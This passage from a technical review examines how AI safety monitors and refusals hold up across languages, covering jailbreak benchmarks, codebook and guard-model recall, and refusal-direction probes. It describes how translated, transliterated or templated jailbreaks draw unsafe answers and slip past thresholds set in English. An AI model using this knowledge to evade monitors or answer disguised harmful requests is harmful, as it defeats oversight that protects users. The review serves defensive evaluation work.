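| Sentence B | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The encoder ranks both pairs correctly and scores 100%, but a threshold of 0.70 accepts both candidates for A and rejects both for B. No single threshold works, because it would have to be at most 0.62 to accept B's translation and above 0.79 to reject A's near miss. Setting a separate threshold for each language solves the problem if A and B are in different languages, but if they are in the same language, the score itself has to improve.

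The other tasks in AfriMTEB have the same limitation. Tests of sentence similarity correlate an encoder's scores with human ratings, and a correlation also doesn't reflect how high or low the scores are overall. For hate speech, the benchmark first trains a linear classifier on labelled examples, so the result indicates what a monitor could do after training on similar data, but not how a threshold chosen on English posts would perform on posts in African languages. The same caution applies to embedding benchmarks for finance, law and medicine.

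Bad results are more informative than good ones. An encoder that can't rank a translation above unrelated sentences has lost the separation that a codebook needs, and calibration won't restore it. A high ranking score rules out that failure but not a score shift.

### Jailbreak tests: the early pattern and its exceptions

The best-known early result comes from MultiJail, a dataset that Deng and colleagues published in 2024, with 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese. Prompts in low-resource languages drew unsafe answers at roughly three times the rate of those in high-resource languages, according to *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026). Many people concluded that chatbots are safest in English and less safe in languages with less training text.

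Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran the same prompts on newer models and found more mixed results. They tested 16 models from five companies, most of them small or fast versions, with up to four settings for the randomness of the output, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million responses.

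English had the highest rate of unsafe answers of all ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Configurations of the same model behave alike, so it is fairer to count only one per model, and English then had the highest rate for 6 of 16 models. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. GPT models often followed the older pattern, giving the most unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

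Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok's Bengali answers were safe but useless because it didn't understand the language. Excluding answers that showed incomprehension changed the rates by less than one percentage point. They also repeated the experiment on XSafety, another multilingual set. English was again worst for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. Whether English is the safest language therefore depends on the model and to some extent on the prompts.

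### Faulty translations and harmless "harmful" prompts

Some of the prompts are poorly translated, and others may be harmless. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translations for Zhang and colleagues and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with notable problems, 11% in total. In the Bengali version, a question about hot-wiring a car is about heating one, and a question about selling drugs refers to medicine. GPT-5.2 classified 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one on how to stop criminals from using a stolen card number.

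These errors would matter even more in a test of a monitor. If a monitor doesn't flag a question about heating a car, the test records a miss even though the monitor is right. Such items lower measured recall only in some languages, which looks just like a real loss of separation. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation between prompts in how much a language changed their difficulty, so mistranslation is a problem of a few extreme items, though these can still shift the result at a strict threshold.

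### Separating a language effect from a prompt effect

To find out where the differences come from, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners have to separate the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. They modelled the chance that model j answers prompt i safely in language L as

P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

where σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first bracket describes the model: θ_j is its general safety and δ_jL a correction for the language. The second describes the task: β_i is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ_L the extra difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, and τ_iL whatever is left over for this prompt in this language. The factor α_i determines how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

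The formula concerns refusals, but the same split helps in thinking about monitors. A term like γ_L moves all prompts in a language together, as a score shift does, so one new threshold per language would cancel it. A term like τ_iL changes the order of the prompts. If it lowers the scores of harmful prompts that were already close to harmless ones, it causes a loss of separation.

For refusals, removing the second term, τ_iL, lowered the model's AUC on held-out results from 0.940 to 0.888. After allowing for the overall effect of each language, 44% of prompts were still harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. High values of τ_iL clustered in concrete kinds of harm such as theft and weapons. If monitor scores behave similarly, setting a separate threshold for each language would recover only part of the lost performance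 in the languages with the least text. As far as the published work shows, nobody has fitted such a model to a monitor's scores.

### The pattern depends on the model and the attack

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in ten languages. The figures below are the percentages of unsafe answers from four of the models, in five of the languages, to 200 plainly worded harmful requests from HarmBench.

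| Model | English | Chinese | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 15.0 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 |

The two large commercial models barely differ between languages. The gap between 1.5% and 6.0% is nine answers out of 200. The smaller open models get much worse in languages with less text.

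Disguising the requests changed which languages were safest. Atil and colleagues used two published jailbreak methods, one that rewrites a request in logical notation and one that surrounds it with a template of instructions. English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe for those in logical notation. With the template, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 5% of requests in Turkish and 82% in Bengali. Atil and colleagues suggest this may be because a model has to be fluent in a language to follow a complicated disguise in it. The models' poor Telugu may therefore protect them from some attacks in that language.

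In a part of this work closer to monitoring, Atil and colleagues embedded the answers with small encoders and trained classifiers to recognise the unsafe ones. The training data contained only answers by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to plain requests. The best F1 score was 0.89 on held-out answers by the same model, but 0.68 on answers by the other five models, with a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.55. The classifiers flagged many safe answers by the other models, apparently because they had learned something about how Qwen writes.

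The classifiers scored higher again on answers to jailbreaks, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.89 for the two methods. F1 rises with the share of unsafe answers in the test, and jailbreaks raise that share, so the higher scores don't show that jailbreaks are easier to catch. If 70% of answers are unsafe, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.82. The best and worst languages changed from one classifier to the next, so the experiment doesn't support a fixed list of languages in which embedding-based classifiers fail.

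### Eighteen languages and four ways to write a prompt

The Minionese benchmark of Ifebi and colleagues covers 18 languages in four tiers, from English and Spanish in the first to Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní in the fourth. It pairs each of 385 harmful English prompts with a harmless one of the same structure and length, and presents both in four forms: translated, translated back and forth, partly translated, and spelled in another script. Three open models with seven or eight billion parameters answered them.

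Llama 3.1 8B answered about 8% of translated prompts in the first tier and over 70% in the third and fourth. The share of combinations of language and form in which it mostly refused fell abruptly, from 75% in the second tier to 31% in the third. Script mattered as well as resources. Although Korean is in the second tier, Llama complied with 99% of Korean prompts once they were in Latin letters.

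There are two reasons to be cautious about this experiment. First, Ifebi and colleagues count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the model misreads a prompt and replies with something harmless. This may be why Llama reaches 100% in Yoruba, far above any rate that Atil and colleagues found for plainly worded requests. Second, the results for script changes are odd. Scottish Gaelic already uses Latin letters, so converting it to Latin letters should change little. Yet Qwen's compliance fell from 90% to zero, so something other than the script must have changed.

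The most useful result for monitors comes from probes they trained on the models' activations, one for each language, to separate the harmful prompts from their harmless partners. In the first three tiers, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers on. These tiers include Swahili, in which Qwen answered 96% of the translated harmful prompts. Qwen complied even though its activations contained the information that a prompt was harmful. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes were close to chance in the later layers.

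Ifebi and colleagues explain this by treating refusal as a threshold. They computed a direction in the activations that separates refused English prompts from answered ones. In their account, a model refuses when a prompt's activations reach far enough along this direction, and the activations of harmful prompts in the third tier often don't. A monitor with a threshold set on English prompts would fail in much the same way. But they trained a separate probe for each language, so the high AUCs show only that a monitor could work if it had labelled examples in each language.

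### What a refusal rate adds to the picture

To refuse a prompt, a model has to understand it, treat it as harmful, and have learned to refuse in that situation. A monitor needs to do only something like the first two, and it often uses a different model to do them. A chatbot's refusal rate therefore doesn't show how well its monitor works. A monitor may flag every harmful Swahili prompt even if the chatbot behind it answers them all.

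Refusal rates do show how much a missed prompt costs. If the monitor's misses and the model's failures are independent, then

harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer = (1 − recall) × unsafe-answer rate

In the invented example from the first section, recall was 57% in English and 33% in a language where all scores fell. Multiplying the miss rates by the rates for Llama 3.1 8B gives 0.43 × 6% = 2.6% in English, and 0.67 × 54% = 36% if the second language is Bengali. The rate of undetected harm is about fourteen times higher in Bengali, even though recall differs by less than a factor of two. With GPT-4o, the same monitor would let through 1.7% in English and 5.4% in Bengali.

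It is optimistic to assume that a probe fails independently of the model's refusals, because the probe reads that model's activations. If the model represents a language badly, the probe and the refusals may both fail on the same prompts. A monitor with its own multilingual encoder is less likely to share the model's failures.

### Guard models: high precision, low recall

Among systems that have had large multilingual tests, guard models are the most similar to embedding-based monitors. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Ant Group compared their guard models with a dozen others. One of their two multilingual test sets is RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in dozens of languages.

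The first two columns of figures below come from their results on RTP-LX. The last column applies the precision formula from the first section, with about 75% of the texts being harmful, as their accuracy figures imply.

| Guard model | Precision | Recall | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 98% | 27% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 95% | 29% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 98% | 35% | 3% |
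| WildGuard | 97% | 39% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 90% | 83% | 29% |
| SingGuard 8B | 93% | 86% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian | 83% | 93% | 61% |

Four of the guards are almost always right when they flag something, but they miss most of the harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues attribute this to under-flagging in languages other than English. That is plausible, but their tables pool all the languages, so a guard that is too lenient about toxicity in every language, including English, would produce the same numbers. On PolyGuardPrompts, their other multilingual set, the same four guards had recall between 34% and 75%, again with precision above 92%.

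The two Qwen3Guard rows show the same model with two settings for borderline cases. Moving from the loose setting to the strict one raises recall from 35% to 83%, so the model had already classified most of the missed prompts as at least questionable. In that sense, the cut-off caused the low recall. The strict setting also makes the false positive rate ten times as high. Precision drops only modestly despite this increase, because three quarters of the test texts are harmful and most flags are therefore still correct. The harmless texts in a toxicity test are probably closer to the borderline than ordinary messages, so the false positive rate should be lower in normal use, though it would still have to fall a long way to reach 1%.

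Monitors can also flag too much text in some languages. Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages. A monitor with this bias and the same threshold for every language would raise more false alarms for German speakers, even though its recall in German would look excellent.

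## How well does a list of English attacks catch the same attacks in Russian, Chinese and Arabic?

A codebook appeals to operators of multilingual services because they may need only one, in one language. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) lists "works language-agnostically" as an advantage of matching prompts against stored attacks. Alanova and colleagues tested this with a codebook of 13,811 English attacks. They machine-translated other prompts, both harmful and harmless, into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and scored the translations against the English list.

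The main encoder was BGE-M3, which turns each prompt into 1,024 numbers. The translators were Google Translate and a small open model called M2M100. Translation errors were left in, since a real attacker would probably leave them in too. The first of the four benchmarks comes from the same public dataset as the codebook. The target threshold for each language was the one that flags about 1% of this benchmark's harmless prompts.

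| Language and translator | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.79 | 1.3% | 27.2% |
| Russian, Google | 0.75 | 1.3% | 24.2% |
| Russian, M2M100 | 0.74 | 1.4% | 24.3% |
| Chinese, Google | 0.75 | 1.5% | 24.7% |
| Chinese, M2M100 | 0.74 | 1.5% | 23.0% |
| Arabic, Google | 0.74 | 1.7% | 24.3% |
| Arabic, M2M100 | 0.73 | 1.7% | 23.5% |

The thresholds for the translations are 0.04 to 0.06 lower than the English one, which is a measure of how far the scores shifted. With its own threshold, each language has almost the same recall as English, so translation must have lowered the scores of harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts. The table slightly overstates the threshold gap for Arabic, because its threshold would have to be somewhat higher to reduce its false positive rate from 1.7% to the English 1.3%.

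Switching from M2M100 to Google raises the threshold by 0.01 in all three languages. Better translation therefore closes part of the gap, but most of it remains, presumably because the embeddings also encode a text's language.

### What the English threshold would miss

If an operator set the threshold to 0.79 on English prompts and used it for every language, the monitor would raise fewer false alarms in the other languages and miss more attacks. Alanova and colleagues don't report how many more, but recall can't exceed the figures in the table, because raising a threshold never catches additional attacks.

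Their other results allow a rough estimate of how many translated attacks reach the English threshold of 0.79. For Russian prompts translated by M2M100, a threshold of 0.670 catches 75.5% of attacks and one of 0.740 catches 24.3%. If the scores follow a bell curve, their mean is 0.705 and their standard deviation is 0.050. The English threshold is then 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and about 5% of the attacks reach it. The same calculation gives between 4% and 7% for the other translations, compared with about 25% of attacks caught in English. However, a bell curve is least reliable this far from the mean, and recall could be well above 5% if some translated attacks closely match a codebook entry.

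Fitting curves to the harmless prompts as well shows how far each group moved. From English to M2M100's Russian, the estimated mean falls by 0.048 for harmless prompts and 0.056 for harmful ones. For its Arabic, it falls by 0.067 and 0.072. Most of the change is therefore a downward shift in both groups, with a small loss of separation between them. The AUC also reflects this loss, falling from 0.830 in English to 0.785 in Russian and 0.765 in Arabic.

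### The same list with a low threshold

Alanova and colleagues also report results for the full codebook, apparently using one much lower threshold for all languages. They don't state the threshold alongside these results, but reading the curves above at 0.66 closely matches their figures.

| Language and translator | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98.1% | 80.1% |
| Russian, Google | 90.8% | 55.5% |
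| Chinese, Google | 88.6% | 52.4% |
| Arabic, Google | 83.5% | 45.8% |
| Russian, M2M100 | 81.6% | 43.9% |
| Chinese, M2M100 | 78.0% | 37.9% |
| Arabic, M2M100 | 69.9% | 29.0% |

In English the monitor catches nearly every attack, but it also flags four out of five harmless prompts. In Arabic translated by M2M100, it misses 30% of attacks and flags 29% of harmless prompts. Recall and false positives fall together from the top of the table to the bottom, as they would if the scores had shifted. No operator could use a monitor with this many false alarms. English seems to be the monitor's best or worst language depending on whether we look only at recall or only at false alarms.

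The two Arabic rows use different translators but the same source prompts, encoder and codebook, and their recall differs by 14 points. If the test had used only one translator, readers would have attributed all of that difference to Arabic.

### The kind of attack matters more than the language

The monitor misses nearly three quarters of the attacks in the first benchmark, even in English and with a threshold chosen for English. The other three benchmarks show how much the miss rate depends on what the harmful prompts look like.

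The second benchmark, safe-guard-prompt-injection, contains many attacks built on familiar templates. A prompt injection is text written to pass off an attacker's instructions as the developer's. The third is JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The fourth is Aegis 2.0 (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), which draws on several collections of real and adversarial prompts. Its labels cover 12 main categories of risk and 9 finer ones, from threats and self-harm to copyright violations.

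The table gives results for BGE-M3 with a separate 1% threshold for each language and benchmark. The ranges cover the six translated versions.

| Benchmark | English threshold | Translated thresholds | English recall | Translated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same source as codebook | 0.79 | 0.73–0.75 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| 2. Templated attacks | 0.68 | 0.66–0.67 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| 3. JailbreakBench | 0.81 | 0.74–0.78 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
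| 4. Aegis 2.0 | 0.81 | 0.73–0.76 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translation never lowers recall by more than 14 points, while recall in English drops by nearly 90 points from the second benchmark to the fourth. On Aegis 2.0, recall is slightly lower in English than in any translation, but the monitor is close to useless in every language, with recall of 3% to 6%. Flagging prompts at random would give 1%.

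English has the highest threshold on every benchmark, so the score shift isn't limited to the first. The English threshold is 0.01 to 0.08 higher than the thresholds for the translations, but it varies by 0.13 between benchmarks. An operator who set the threshold on harmless English prompts like those in the second benchmark would have chosen about 0.68, and far more than 1% of harmless English prompts from any of the other three would then have triggered false alarms.

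Alanova and colleagues classify the first two benchmarks as templated, and say that similarity to the codebook transfers well between languages on benchmarks of this kind. The recall figures don't support this grouping, because recall on the first benchmark is much closer to recall on JailbreakBench than to recall on the second. One reason may be that the first benchmark isn't purely templated. According to HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), a review by an AI security company, it mixes prompt injections with direct requests for harmful content.

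The codebook may also cover only part of that mixture. The full dataset has 32,029 unsafe prompts, and at most 10,000 of them can be in its test portion, so the training portion must contain at least 22,000. Alanova and colleagues started from 15,237 and don't explain how they chose them. They removed duplicates and malformed or very short prompts, then kept only those that at least one of two guard models judged unsafe. If the initial 15,237 left out one of the two kinds of unsafe prompt, the codebook would have few close matches for that kind.

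High recall on the second benchmark may also overstate how well detection works. HiddenLayer warns that many public datasets contain too many weak variants of well-known attacks, which makes detectors look better than they are, though it doesn't assess this particular dataset.

The labels in Aegis 2.0 could explain part of the failure on it, but they can't be the main explanation. Annotators agreed about 74% of the time, and they labelled whole conversations, so a prompt can count as unsafe because of what the chatbot answered. However, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compares fifteen guard models in detail, and twelve of them reached F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.87 on Aegis 2.0 prompts. The codebook's best F1 score in English is 0.71, which it reaches by flagging 96% of the harmless prompts.

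### Why harmless prompts on the same topic defeat similarity

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. In one example, the harmful request is for a business model for a fake charity that enriches its founder, and the harmless one is for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations in this way. A codebook entry about charity scams would be close to both requests.

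The difficulty is easy to see if the embedding of a prompt is roughly a topic part t plus an intent part i. Its similarity to the nearest codebook entry c is then

s = t · c + i · c

If two prompts share a topic and a nearest entry, their first terms are equal, so their scores can differ only in the second. The first term, which reflects topic, is usually the larger one because encoders learn to place texts about the same thing close together. Michail and colleagues found a related imbalance in their near misses, where changing a name shifted the similarity more than changing any other kind of word.

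Across many topics, the first term adds noise because it is large for topics that the codebook covers well and small for those it covers badly. To avoid false alarms, the threshold has to be higher than the scores of harmless questions about well-covered topics, but many harmful requests about badly covered topics then score below it. This problem doesn't come from translation, and it remains even with a separate threshold for each language.

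On JailbreakBench, the AUC with BGE-M3 is about 0.70 in most languages. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, their averages are only about three quarters of a standard deviation apart, compared with 2.5 standard deviations for the invented English monitor in the first section. Such curves would give a recall of only about 6% at a 1% false positive rate, but the measured recall is between 14% and 23%. The codebook may contain some of the harmful requests or close variants, since 45 of the 100 come from older public collections, and this may explain the extra recall.

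JailbreakBench is small, so the exact figures are sensitive to a few prompts. With 100 harmless prompts, a 1% limit allows one false alarm, so one or two prompts determine the threshold. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their harmless prompts are borderline. If one of these scores high, it can raise the threshold enough that the monitor misses many harmful prompts.

Other kinds of detector have trouble with such prompts too. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that tracks how a language model's uncertainty about the next word changes over the course of a prompt. The detector was worse at telling attacks from harmless prompts when the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench than when they came from ordinary conversations. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) tested commercial filters, small classifiers and language models,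 and found that they reject harmless text because it superficially resembles harmful text. A codebook is especially prone to this error because it stores no harmless examples for comparison.

### Encoders that tie in English can differ in Chinese

Alanova and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more multilingual encoders, multilingual-e5-large and jina-embeddings-v3. These results are for the first benchmark, with M2M100 translating into Chinese and recall again measured at a 1% false positive rate.

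| Encoder | English AUC | English recall | Chinese AUC | Chinese recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 0.830 | 25.6% | 0.781 | 21.6% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.852 | 24.4% | 0.733 | 4.8% |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.767 | 12.4% | 0.726 | 10.1% |

An English test would show little difference between BGE-M3 and multilingual-e5-large, but in Chinese, BGE-M3 catches more than four times as many attacks. Their AUCs differ much less. Multilingual-e5-large even has a slightly higher AUC than jina-embeddings-v3, which catches twice as many attacks in Chinese.

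Multilingual-e5-large is also weak in Chinese on Aegis 2.0. Its AUC for the two Chinese versions is 0.535 and 0.510, hardly better than guessing, compared with 0.59 to 0.64 in the other languages. A new threshold wouldn't fix this, because the scores barely separate harmful text from harmless text. When Kim and colleagues searched a mixed pool with Chinese questions, the same encoder ranked many irrelevant Chinese passages at the top. It may give unusual weight to features that Chinese texts share, but neither experiment tested this.

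On the templated attacks of the second benchmark, jina-embeddings-v3 matches or beats BGE-M3's recall in every language, reaching 91.3% for Chinese translated by Google. English scores on that benchmark are also higher than translated ones with all three encoders. With multilingual-e5-large, the threshold for 1% false positives is 0.874 in English and between 0.851 and 0.856 in the translations. This gap of about 0.02 is larger than it looks because most of the encoder's scores fall in a narrow range.

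### A larger codebook flags more of everything

To see how much the size of the list matters, Alanova and colleagues also ran random portions of the codebook. On the first benchmark, going from a quarter of the entries to all of them had these effects:

| Language and translator | Recall, quarter | Recall, full | False positives, quarter | False positives, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.8% | 98.1% | 63.2% | 80.1% |
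| Russian, Google | 77.1% | 90.8% | 32.8% | 55.5% |
| Arabic, M2M100 | 52.0% | 69.9% | 15.6% | 29.0% |

Both rates rise in every language because new entries can raise scores but can't lower them. Quadrupling the codebook had nearly the same effect as lowering the threshold, since the extra entries don't seem to improve the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two groups' averages goes from 1.29 to 1.24 standard deviations in English and from 1.06 to 1.07 in Arabic.

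The added entries were chosen at random from one source. An entry for a new type of attack could help much more, because it would raise the scores of harmful prompts that previously had no close match in the list.

The corresponding results for the second benchmark contain an error. At a fixed threshold, adding entries to the codebook can't lower recall or the false positive rate. Yet when the codebook grows from three quarters to full size, recall falls in four of the seven versions, and in a fifth, M2M100's Arabic, the false positive rate falls while recall stays the same. The full-size figures for these five versions match results that Alanova and colleagues report elsewhere for a threshold of 0.70, whereas the figures for English and Google's Russian fit a threshold of 0.66. The results therefore mix two thresholds and don't show that a larger codebook reduces recall.

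When a library also stores harmless examples, adding to it can remove false alarms as well as create them. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu whose library holds both safe and violating posts. Each stored post votes on a new post only if their similarity reaches the stored post's own threshold, and a safe post can outvote violating ones. Lu and colleagues also trained a separate model to summarise posts before comparison, so their good results don't come from the voting alone.

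### The proposed global threshold of 0.66

Alanova and colleagues recommend a global threshold of 0.66, so the operator wouldn't need to detect each prompt's language. They say they calibrated it on English validation data to keep false positives near 1%, and that the rate stays near 1% in most of the cross-lingual settings.

The paper's tables contradict this on three of the four benchmarks. On the first benchmark, false positive rates for translated prompts are between 25.5% and 36.5% at thresholds from 0.656 to 0.691. The full-codebook results on that benchmark, which fit a threshold of 0.66, range from 29% to 80%. The corresponding false positive rates are 32% to 55% on JailbreakBench and 7% to 12% on Aegis 2.0.

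The value of 0.66 does fit the second benchmark, where the 1% thresholds lie between 0.656 and 0.679. It probably came from there, although the validation data that Alanova and colleagues describe come from the same source as the first benchmark, where the 1% threshold for English is 0.79. A deployment that adopted 0.66 expecting the stated 1% would flag most English prompts if its harmless traffic resembled the first benchmark.

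### Two sets of AUC figures

The paper gives two sets of AUC figures for BGE-M3 that should be identical. Both list 0.993 for English on the second benchmark, but for the translations, one ranges from 0.847 to 0.884 and the other from 0.977 to 0.991. The first set suggests that translation makes templated attacks much harder to distinguish, while the second suggests that it makes almost no difference.

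The higher figures are the credible ones. For M2M100's Russian, the detailed results give a recall of 82.9% at 1% false positives, 90.7% at 3.0% and 93.1% at 4.6%. Recall can only rise as the false positive rate rises, so the area under the curve is at least

0.829 × 0.020 + 0.907 × 0.016 + 0.931 × 0.954 = 0.92

The lower set gives 0.854 for this version, which is impossible if the detailed results are right.

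A coarse search seems to have produced the low figures. In another table for this benchmark, every threshold is either 0.60 or 0.70. At 0.70, the monitor catches 70.9% of the Russian attacks and flags 0.1% of the harmless prompts. Straight lines from the bottom left corner of the graph to this point and on to the top right corner enclose an area of

(1 + 0.709 − 0.001) / 2 = 0.854

which is exactly the published value. The other translations match to within about 0.001. Such a curve has only one useful point and leaves out most of the area under the real one.

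The same coarse table lists a threshold of 0.60 for English and 0.70 for every translation, which would mean that scores shift in the opposite direction. The finer search reverses the order, with 0.679 for English and 0.656 to 0.667 for the translations. The coarse English entry can't be right, because lowering a threshold can't reduce false positives. It lists a false positive rate of at most 0.4% at 0.60, but the finer results show 2.6% at the higher threshold of 0.649.

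A second discrepancy has no such explanation. One table gives an AUC of 0.618 for English on JailbreakBench, which would make English the hardest language for the monitor, while the other gives 0.719, which would make it the easiest. English recall at a threshold of about 0.714 also differs between two detailed tables, at 41% in one and 56% in the other, so the figures may come from different runs.

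### Blocked attacks and prevented harm

Alanova and colleagues then sent the harmful prompts to three small or older chatbots, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with and without the codebook filtering them first. On average, the codebook reduced successful attacks by 96% on the first benchmark, 50% on the second, 44% on JailbreakBench and 19% on Aegis 2.0.

The first figure can't come from a 1% false positive rate, because recall on that benchmark is at most 26% at that rate. For the Russian translations produced by M2M100, the published success rates imply that only 8 of 500 attacks got past the filter. Based on the bell curves fitted earlier, a threshold that catches that many attacks would also flag about nine in ten harmless prompts.

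On the second benchmark, which is more informative, the filter blocked about 72% of the attacks with Qwen3-4B and M2M100's Russian translations, but successful attacks fell by only 53%, from 94 to 44. If the filter had missed successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often, about 27 successful ones would have remained. The attacks it missed were therefore more likely than average to succeed. A plausible reason is that familiar templates are easy to match and chatbots have also learned to refuse them. Multiplying a monitor's miss rate by a chatbot's unsafe-answer rate, as in the previous section, would then underestimate the harm that gets through.

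These counts also contain errors. For JailbreakBench, Alanova and colleagues divide by 500 although the set has only 100 harmful prompts, so the unfiltered success rates are five times too low. Several rows for GPT-3.5 Turbo are identical to those for Llama 3.2. The broad difference between benchmarks is probably real, but comparisons between individual chatbots aren't reliable.

### Languages outside the experiment

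Russian, Chinese and Arabic all have plenty of text for training encoders and translators, so the experiment did not test any low-resource language. It also used only translations of English prompts, so it did not test attacks originally written in those languages with local slang or references. Shifts may be larger in other languages. In the test by Tan and colleagues, BGE-M3 placed Tamil translations further from their originals than Chinese ones, so an English codebook would probably give Tamil attacks even lower scores.

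## In low-resource languages, is the sign of harm missing or only shifted?

When a chatbot answers a harmful request in Khmer that it would refuse in English, its activations may contain no sign that the request is harmful, or the sign may be there but be too weak to trigger a refusal. The refusal rate doesn't show which is the case. If the sign is missing, a monitor that reads the activations needs a model that represents the language better, but if its scores have only shifted, it needs a new threshold.

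The two explanations predict different measurements. Suppose that in some language the harmful prompts have a mean score of m_H and the harmless ones a mean of m_N, and that both groups follow bell curves with standard deviation σ. Then

AUC = Φ((m_H − m_N) / (σ√2))

best threshold = (m_H + m_N) / 2

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean, and the best threshold is the one with the fewest errors when both groups are equally large. The AUC depends on the difference between the means, and the threshold depends on their sum. If both means fall by the same amount, the AUC stays put and the best threshold falls. If the sign of harm is missing, the two means coincide, the AUC is 0.5 and no threshold helps. There is also a mixed case, in which only the harmful mean falls, and then the AUC and the best threshold both go down.

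In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the PolyRefuse dataset by translating harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. They concluded that models often fail to separate the two kinds of prompt outside English, which is close to saying that the sign of harm is missing. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) extended the dataset to 23 languages and reached the opposite conclusion.

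### Refusals in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The high-resource tier has ten languages with more than 1% each, and the middle tier has seven with 0.1% to 1% each. The low-resource tier is Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language has 572 harmful test prompts and 500 harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that three open models refused.

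| Tier | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85.6 | 83.5 | 94.5 | 87.9 |
| Middle | 74.4 | 69.8 | 92.5 | 78.9 |
| Low | 28.8 | 32.5 | 70.3 | 43.9 |

GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were refusals. It agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of 600 answers in low-resource languages. Most of its errors were answers that it labeled as refusals and the annotators did not, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower.

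The models also refused about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource tier. Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones in Amharic, and 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yoruba, so its refusals in these languages had little to do with whether a prompt was harmful.

### How to build a harmfulness direction

Aziz and colleagues then looked for the sign of harm in the activations. For each prompt x they took h(x), the model's activations at the last token in one layer. They averaged these lists over harmful prompts to get μ_H and over harmless prompts to get μ_N. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1:

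v = (μ_H − μ_N) / |μ_H − μ_N|

and a prompt's harmfulness score is its position along that direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

In an invented example, each prompt has two activations instead of several thousand. If μ_H is (5, 3) and μ_N is (2, −1), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt scores 5.4 and the average harmless one 0.4. A new prompt with activations (4, 2) scores 4.0, much closer to the harmful average.

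The direction in their main tests pools prompts from the ten high-resource languages only. They chose the layer where removing the direction from the activations reduced refusals most, which was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. Removing it cut the refusal rate for harmful high-resource prompts to nearly zero in Qwen and to less than 15% in the other two models, so the direction affects whether the model refuses.

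### The scores fall, but the AUC stays high

When Aziz and colleagues scored the low-resource prompts along this direction, the AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them. Several combinations of model and language had a high AUC but a low refusal rate. The harmful prompts still scored lower on average than their high-resource counterparts. The shift explanation predicts this pattern, but lower harmful scores would also fit the mixed case, and the AUC weakened in some languages.

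Thresholds set on high-resource languages often worked poorly for low-resource ones, especially with Qwen and Llama. One or two labelled examples per class from the target language were often enough to improve the F1 score. Keeping the original direction and changing only the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction from the same examples.

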